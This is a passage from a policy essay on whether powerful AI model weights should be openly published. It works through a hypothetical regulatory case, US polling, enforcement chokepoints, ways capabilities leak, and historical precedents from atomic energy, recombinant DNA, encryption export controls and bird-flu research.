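None of the three makes a model's tier depend on rivals as explicitly as DeepSeek's policy does, though what counts as "at or near the frontier" in MAIAM also changes when somebody builds a better model.

### One model through the procedure

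Suppose a country combines these ideas. Its parliament has set a limit on acceptable risk after hearing from a citizens' assembly. A public institute tests models, and a regulator decides within 60 days whether they can be released. A company wants to publish a new model called Heron and sends the institute two versions, one without safeguards.

Before testing a model, the institute writes down which attackers it is concerned about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends describing them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might be useless to a lone graduate with $10,000 and six months but valuable to a well-equipped group of twenty. Doing this first stops anyone from choosing the attacker to suit the results, much as medical researchers register their analysis before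 a trial.

In the hacking test, Heron completes an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and the best existing open model completes it in three. Ten attempts are too few to show that Heron is better, so the institute runs 100 with each. Heron succeeds in 52 and the open model in 31, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

In the biology test, volunteers without laboratory training plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. With web search alone, 10% produce a workable plan. With the best open model, 22% do, and with the unprotected version of Heron, 34% do. Heron's marginal risk on this test is therefore 12 percentage points compared with the best open model, or 24 compared with web search alone. Scientists can measure both figures, but lawmakers have to decide which one to use.

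The regulator can allow publication, allow only a closed service or forbid any release. It rules out forbidding release because Heron is useful to doctors and the company can monitor a closed service for misuse. If hacking were the only risk, the regulator might let defenders use Heron for six months to find and repair weaknesses, and then allow publication. But six months would not be long enough to prepare for the biological risks.

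Experts then estimate how much publication would raise the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic. Their answers range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If such a pandemic killed 10 million people, publication would cause between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year on average. Suppose it would also save 2,000 lives a year that a closed service would not, by bringing medical advice to clinics without reliable internet. Deaths and lives saved would then be equal if publication raised the probability by 1 in 5,000 (2,000 ÷ 10 million), which is well within the experts' range.

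More research could narrow that range. But people who agreed on the exact probability could still disagree about two questions on which biologists have no special authority: whether, say, a 1% chance of 10 million deaths is worse than the certain loss of 100,000 lives, and whether it is fair to endanger one group to help another.

The formula in MAIAM also leaves this choice open. It permits the widest access at which the expected risk stays within a tolerance, R_max, which the regulating body chooses. For example, Heron's risk might be 9 if anyone can download it, 5 if only vetted users can, and 2 if it stays on the company's computers. With the same test results, a tolerance of 6 would allow vetted users to download it, while a tolerance of 3 would keep it on the company's computers.

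Parliament also has to decide what to do when tests find no danger. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that in the same month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A law that required proof of safety would keep every highly capable model closed, but if regulators needed proof of danger to block a release, developers could release models that testers did not understand.

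In Heron's case, the regulator must use the cautious end of the experts' range under parliament's limit. It allows a closed service, refuses publication and schedules a review in twelve months. At the review, the company could submit a version trained without the most dangerous biology texts, or show that vaccine production has become faster. A foreign company might also have published an equally capable model by then. If so, Heron's marginal risk would fall from 12 points to zero compared with open models, but would still be 24 points compared with web search. A law that used only the comparison with existing open models would allow the gradual accumulation of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

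The company appeals to a tribunal. The judges can examine whether the institute followed its own method, whether the evidence supports the finding and whether the regulator treated other companies the same way. They cannot replace parliament's limit with their own. Heron's weights stay closed during the appeal, because publication would make the ruling irrelevant. Opponents of a release also need a chance to appeal, so the law should require an interval, perhaps 30 days, between approval and publication. Otherwise a hospital could win its case after thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

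### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want rules before release, but most recent polls do not mention open weights. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, has one of the clearest questions on who should decide. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked whether government review should be compulsory. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked who should win when the government and a company disagree. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked about "expert-level AI" in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Such AI performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, so it closely resembles AGI.

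| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Must developers meet national safety standards before release, or may they decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough? | Standards 86%, developers 7% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
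| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say in disputes over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, unsure 35% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should the federal government be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Who should determine whether and how to develop expert-level AI? | Scientific bodies and national regulators ahead of technology companies |

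The 86% does not reflect a general preference for regulation. When Demand Progress asked the same voters about business as a whole, 45% worried about too much government regulation and 44% about too little. On AI, 21% worried about too much and 68% about too little.

Support for the government is weaker when people are asked who should prevail in a dispute. In a Verasight poll conducted within a week of the order against Claude Fable 5, just under half chose the government and more than a third were unsure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The 80% who would let the government block a risky system were answering an easier question, because its wording assumes that somebody has already found the risk.

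Poll answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards. A poll that offered only open release or a ban on it could therefore greatly overstate how restrictive the public wants to be.

In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Nobody can guarantee one for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so this result suggests opposition to releasing an AGI openly. But the question did not mention open weights, and some respondents may not have realised that releasing them rules out a guaranteed off switch.

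The public's trust in government has limits too. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults, taken during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use and surveillance. People can, without contradiction, want the government to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model and also want the company to be able to refuse the government.

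Few voters treat AI as an urgent issue. It came last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). But Democrats and Republicans in the poll agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, launched the new organisation that commissioned the poll.

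Some pollsters have asked about open release directly. The AI Policy Institute covered open-sourcing powerful models in its second poll and reported that voters leaned towards caution. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll that asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". The experts were split even though the question stated the danger as a fact, so expertise evidently does not settle the matter.

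### What happened when people deliberated

A poll records what people think before they have heard much evidence. AI companies have tried slower ways of consulting the public, but mainly about how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small research model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

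OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge a model's answers, and changed some of its published rules in response. Meta ran a forum with Stanford University in 2023 that was closer to a citizens' assembly. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users.

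These exercises did not ask participants whether to publish a model's weights. The results were not binding, and Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which suggestions to adopt. In 2024, Belgium's government asked 60 residents chosen by lot a broader question about what they wanted from AI in Europe. Their report was advice to politicians.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes workshops in which some participants proposed making openness mandatory. Others worried that people would expect more of open models than of closed ones, which could burden the volunteers who build them. Many of the participants' proposals favoured smaller models for purposes such as health care and climate research, so their support for openness does not imply support for releasing an AGI openly.

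To decide about AGI, a government could ask an assembly to make the choice in the Heron example. Members would hear why the experts' estimates differ, question people who would gain or lose from publication, and vote on how much risk to accept. Parliament could promise in advance either to adopt any limit that two-thirds of the assembly supported or to put that limit to a referendum. The regulator would then have to apply the limit to every developer, including any the government favoured.

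## Could a decision against open release be enforced?

When the regulator in the Heron example refuses publication, it has to stop people from copying a file. Three trillion weights, stored at four bits each, take up 1.5 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could target the chips used for training, the developer, the sites that host models, the people who run the models, or the criminals who misuse them.

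### Before training: chips and clusters

Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. A government that controls the supply can therefore influence developers at home and abroad. American limits on chip sales have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of their Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Washington has also loosened the limits, deciding in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts.

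Using chip controls to prevent open release would also restrict closed models, because companies train both on the same chips. A narrower rule would require a permit for very large training runs and forbid the permit holder to publish the resulting model without approval. Officials would then need to know who was training which models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but it never finished the rule. Developers with Chinese chips or more efficient methods would escape a permit system. A weather service that needed a large cluster for forecasting might also have to wait for a permit.

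### Before publication: the developer

A ban is easiest to enforce before publication, when one company may hold the only copies. That company has offices, bank accounts and executives whom a court can punish. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a single letter from the Commerce Department, and the government lifted the order once the company agreed to extra safeguards.

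The penalty has to deter the company from releasing the weights, because no one can retrieve them afterward. A fine of $50 million will not stop a company that expects to gain $100 million from the release, and a start-up close to bankruptcy may ignore any fine. Lawmakers could make executives personally liable. They could also require the company to store its weights so that no employee can copy them out without a second person's approval.

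American export law is a poor basis for a ban on open release. It generally does not cover published software, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that even the June order fitted the legal definition of an export. Just Security argued in 2025 that export controls on open models would also force developers to check every recipient's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse in the United States. A lasting ban would probably need a new statute, which would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

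A domestic ban would not stop foreign developers or anyone who trained an already public model past the legal limit. Most customers could still buy access to a closed service, so the ban would mainly hurt people who need their own copy, such as a hospital with confidential records or a researcher who studies how models work inside.

### At distribution: hosting sites

Most people download open models from a few sites, and the best known belongs to an American company, Hugging Face. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an executive order in the summer of 2026 that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would remove the easiest source of a banned model, but users could still get it from Alibaba's hosting site, ModelScope, or from file-sharing networks that have no central operator.

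The host would also have to recognise modified versions of the banned model. A site can automatically block an exact copy of a file, but fine-tuning or compression produces a different file. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*. A cautious host might delete thousands of harmless models to avoid liability.

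Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that a ban would be worthwhile even if weights spread around the world within minutes. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. That is plausible for ordinary companies, but the comparison with guns is weaker for determined attackers, because seizing a gun reduces the number in circulation, while deleting one copy of a model leaves all the others available.

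### At use: cloud providers and businesses

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models at full capacity. Most users rent it, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and MacCarthy points out that an American ban could apply to those companies. A cloud provider can refuse to offer a banned model and can verify who its large customers are, but it can less easily see what a customer runs on a rented machine. Criminals can also use stolen accounts or foreign providers. A model with 35 billion weights can run on a single powerful desktop computer.

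Governments have the most control over their own purchases. A defence bill in December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days, and every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, Sharma reports. Sharma thinks an outright ban on downloads may be unlawful. Congressional committees have also put pressure on private businesses by investigating Airbnb and the coding company Cursor over their use of Chinese AI, according to Open Source For You.

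The same outlet reports that US officials accept they cannot realistically remove models that companies have already downloaded. It puts Chinese models at 45–46% of the business traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A ban would therefore disrupt many law-abiding companies. The Atlantic Council warns that it would also disrupt start-ups and scientists, and would rather "regulate conduct, not code".

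A foreign developer such as Moonshot could lose revenue if American companies stopped hosting its models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it. Requiring safety tests for access to the American market, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* also proposes, would give Moonshot a reason to submit Kimi for testing, but it would not influence a developer that earned nothing in the United States.

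### After harm: criminal law

Criminal law burdens legitimate users least, because it restricts people only after they commit a crime. It can also work across borders when governments cooperate. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. Finland had arrested another alleged member and sent him to the United States (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

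The British sentences came about two years after the attack. Hackers who work for a hostile state, or live in one, may never face trial. Scattered Spider also recruited teenagers, and a specialist Uren cites says the FBI waits until suspects turn 18 to arrest them. Punishment afterwards is least adequate for an engineered pandemic, because its makers might expect to die in it and no court could compensate its victims.

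### Four ways a capability leaks

Even if a country enforces its ban perfectly at home, the capability can still become public if someone publishes an equivalent model abroad. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. For hacking in 2026, it mostly determined who had easy access, since the head start Anthropic had given defenders lasted about five months before GLM-5.3 ended it.

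Theft is a second route. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of an unreleased model, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. Large models are somewhat protected because they take longer to copy. A thief could copy a 1.5-terabyte model in 20 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying would take 33 hours, giving the company more time to notice. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, which would strengthen one rival without giving everyone access, but an activist or a criminal might publish it.

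Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, without breaking into the other company's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers had averaged 2,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $800,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

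Researchers disagree about how much a rival gains from distillation. Uren reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers its effect overstated. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. A distilled model learns only from the answers its makers can collect, and American services refuse many hacking requests. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities, though its developer can stop distillation completely only by selling no access.

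Training also gets cheaper, so people who could not afford to build a capability when it was new can build it later. GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, cost roughly $43,000 to train. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same standard in three hours for about $73. The cost had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If costs fell at that rate for larger models, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $64 million in three years and $10 million in five. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them would miss more of them every year.

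### How long closure delays access

Suppose a domestic developer would have published the weights of its closed model, and an open foreign model will later match that model. A domestic ban then delays public access from the planned publication date until the foreign model catches up, or not at all if the foreign model catches up first. AISI's July estimate for hacking put the foreign model's lag at four to seven months. A ban would delay access by that long if the developer had planned to publish at once, but by only one to four months if it had planned to wait three months.

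The leading American developers already keep their best models closed, so an American ban today would add little immediate delay and would mainly guard against one of them changing its policy. The delay also would not grow with each new model, because each new capability would still become public four to seven months after it first appeared.

If the main foreign publishers also restrict release, the relevant lag becomes that of the best developer still free to publish. The table puts this lag at 15 months, purely for illustration. If a ban covers every large developer, the capability stays private until a smaller group can afford to rebuild it. The last two rows assume that training costs $1 billion now, that this cost falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that the group has $50 million.

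| Who may not publish | Who publishes first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the leading country | A Chinese developer | 4 to 7 months |
| Developers in the leading country and China | A developer elsewhere | 15 months |
| All large developers | A group with $50 million | About 39 months |
| All large developers, but a thief takes the weights | The thief, after 10 months | 10 months |

If the capability cost $10 billion to train, as an AGI well might, the same group would need nearly six years. A single theft could still end the delay at any time.

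China's draft export rules offer simplified licensing for open-source exports, AsiaOne reports, which puts China in the position described by the first row. But in July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne cites. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will tolerate increasingly dangerous releases for long. Even if both governments imposed a ban, each would want a way to verify that the other was enforcing it.

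A ban in only one country could also shift users to foreign models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and Just Security argues that shutting down American open development would push more of the world toward them without slowing China. If the country's developers had been publishing models close to the frontier, the ban would delay useful applications as long as harmful ones.

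### What defenders can do in that time

In four months, defenders with early access to a closed model can find and fix many flaws in their software and distribute the repairs before attackers have an equivalent model. In July 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. AI tools probably found them, according to Uren's newsletter.

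Installing repairs is slower. The American telecoms company Verizon found in its 2025 report on data breaches that organisations took a median of 32 days to repair known flaws in internet-facing devices, and fully repaired only 54% of them during the year. If finding and fixing a flaw takes six weeks and installing the repair takes another five, a careful organisation finishes in under three months, but a hospital with old, unmaintained equipment may never install the repair.

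Vaccines take longer because their makers have to test them on volunteers rather than on a computer, wait for an immune response, check for side effects, and then manufacture and deliver doses to millions of people. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine that December. Those eleven months already exceed the longest delay in the table's first row, and most of the world's population was still unvaccinated a year after the genome was published.

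Defenders can also repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it, but they can rarely develop a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet. In four to seven months, a government could stockpile masks, expand sewage monitoring for new diseases and require companies that make DNA to check their orders. A delay of 39 months would give it time to build vaccine factories and improve ventilation in hospitals. For biological risks, a ban in one country therefore provides much less protection than one that also covers the main foreign publishers.

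### Enforcing a decision for openness

A society might instead decide that AGI should be open, while every developer capable of building it prefers to keep it closed. This decision is easier to enforce than a ban in one respect, because the government has to get a developer to publish only once, while it must enforce a ban continuously. But the government has to overcome the commercial interest of the leading developer, which usually has the most to lose by publishing.

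To compel publication, a legislature would need to empower officials to demand a model's weights and to find models that developers use only internally. Otherwise a developer could avoid the law by never launching its best system. Inspectors would also have to check that the developer had published the full model and not a weakened copy, for example by running the same tests on the internal and published versions. Taking the weights would probably require compensation in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution. A court might also treat the order as compelled speech. Developers who expected such orders could move abroad or invest less in training.

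Paying developers to publish avoids most of these legal problems. In the earlier two-company example, when the follower publishes, the leader earns 6 by staying closed and 3 by publishing too, so the government would have to offer at least 3. If the follower stayed closed, the leader would give up 7 by publishing. Paying for open release is therefore cheaper when open rivals have already reduced the owner's profits. In 1839, France similarly granted pensions to Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner in exchange for an early photographic process, which it then published. A government could also offer cheap computing power instead of cash to developers who agree to publish, much as the Manhattan Institute proposal offers antitrust protection.

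The remaining choice is for public institutions to build the model. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Switzerland has done this kind of public development on a small scale. In September 2025, two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with weights, code and training data open to inspection. The largest version has 70 billion weights, about one forty-third as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that wanted a public AGI would need a budget in the billions, priority access to chips and electricity, and permission to pay researchers far more than ordinary civil servants.

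## What happened when dangerous knowledge was restricted before?

Physicists, biologists and cryptographers have had to decide whether to share knowledge that could do great harm and that nobody could take back. Five such episodes, from 1946 to 2026, offer some evidence about when restraint lasts. They are not a representative sample, because historians write most about dramatic disputes, and a perfectly kept secret would not appear in any history.

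### Atomic energy, 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. The committee relied on five consultants: David Lilienthal, who chaired the group and ran a public power agency, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and three business executives. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease all the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium.

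The consultants did not think a simple ban on bombs would work. The same uranium can fuel a power station or a weapon, so inspectors would have had to guess what a mine's owner intended. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, and other countries would have warning long before a bomb existed.

The plan required the United States to share what it knew. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that this would end the American monopoly sooner, but argued that the monopoly would disappear anyway. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had already estimated that other countries would catch up with the United States and Britain within four years.

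The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) added punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. Each government wanted the other to give up its main protection first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it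 knew whether inspection worked. In a later statement to the United Nations, the Soviet delegation insisted that the General Assembly had asked for prohibition as well as control.

On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect. Better drafting might not have saved it, because Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov, who followed the talks closely, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

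No Soviet official had helped write the plan, and neither had anyone from the Belgian Congo. The Authority would have controlled the Congo's ore, which had supplied most of the uranium for the wartime bomb project.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet agents. Secrecy about the design lasted about as long as Bush and Conant had expected. Limits on materials have worked better. Eighty years after the first American test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because making enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants that are hard to build and hide.

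### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and copying the DNA of animal viruses inside them.

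The pause lasted seven months and had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work biologists had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still advised against the most dangerous experiments.

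The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, after several years without the accidents that people had feared.

Biologists could easily comply with the pause because it was short, covered only a few experiments and nobody had to give up a product. A biologist who broke it would also have had trouble publishing the result or getting another grant. Compliance weakened once money was at stake. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to copy the insulin gene, which could provide a valuable new source of the drug. The team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the material.

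Asilomar also drew criticism for leaving out the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

Some people who lived near the laboratories did get a say afterwards. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to study the matter. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with some precautions beyond the NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. The residents reached a conclusion close to the scientists', which suggests lay people can judge a technical risk if they have time and access to experts. But they were deciding for only one city, and the research had continued elsewhere in the meantime.

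### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The export licensing that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court also applied to companies that sold strong encryption. Officials set the policy on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Congress debated bills to relax the controls but did not pass them. The people whose messages would be less secure, most of them foreigners, had no part in the decision.

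Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying keys on idle computers.

Each extra bit doubles the work, so at the same speed a 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. A limit set in bits went out of date as computers improved, like a legal threshold based on training computation.

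The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for almost three years and dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code in book form, and volunteers in Europe scanned it and rebuilt the program.

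American companies stood to lose a lot of business under the export controls, because online shopping needed strong encryption and foreign competitors could sell it without US government approval. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended loosening the controls. Thirteen of its sixteen members had received secret briefings, and the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy well without secret information. In January 2000, under pressure from industry and from lawsuits over whether code was protected speech, the government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review.

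The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption. For years many people abroad used browsers with 40-bit keys because American companies couldn't easily export stronger ones. The controls also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s, which their software still supported.

Of these cases, PGP is the most like model weights, because a copy works at once for anyone with a suitable computer. But encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread did far less harm than the spread of a dangerous model might. The episode is good evidence that software is hard to contain once published, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a government should try to stop publication.

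### Transmissible bird flu, 2011 to 2013

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed nearly 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a substitute for people. Both teams had American funding and wanted to know which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that the teams' papers would help someone start a pandemic.

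In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of flu experiments without the methods. The board had no power over the journals, but they delayed publication. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The plan to withhold the methods lasted about three months. The US government could not find a practical and lawful way to give the details only to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in September, and copies of the papers had circulated. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing everything after a delay.

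The advisory board changed its mind in March, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and granted one in April. By late June anyone could read both papers in full.

Specialists made nearly all these decisions. People in Indonesia, Egypt and other countries where H5N1 was killing people had the most to gain from better monitoring and much to lose from a laboratory accident. No public body asked them what they wanted.

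The restrictions on experiments lasted longer than the restriction on information. Few laboratories could do such work safely, most of their researchers knew each other, and nearly all depended on public money, which officials can withhold much more easily than a fact that dozens of people already know. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government went further and suspended its funding for experiments that might make flu and some related threats more dangerous.

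After publication in June 2012, anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment still needed virus samples, a secure laboratory and years of training, so most of the obstacles to misuse remained. Publishing an AGI's weights would remove most of the equivalent obstacles, because the model could supply much of the skill itself.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards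 designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described its methods openly because the attacks affected no system in use. The December findings, however, concern algorithms that people rely on now, and publishing a method before those users had switched would have exposed them.

Nobody outside the talks knows exactly how the companies and the government shared the decision. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private discussions had gone on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some officials feared that China would steal the work. On 2 December, three US agencies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) publicly mentioned the discoveries without naming any algorithm.

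The government may also have gone beyond limiting publication. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the NSA had asked AI companies to stop AI-powered cryptography research. Anthropic had paused this work since October, Google had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused. The NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important results first. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI down, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (8 December 2026).

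The public, academic cryptographers and most of the security industry had no part in this. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that people who secure systems must rely on scraps of information, and fears that they will rush into costly changes that break important services. Even the British government depended on what the Americans chose to tell it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery from them through classified channels.

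Cryptographers soon began to work out the secret. Soghoian describes how one of them, Filippo Valsorda, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted organisations to replace and inferred that the weakness might affect a widely used family called elliptic curves. Defenders would have had no reason to hurry without a warning, but a warning specific enough for them to act on also helps attackers work out where to look.

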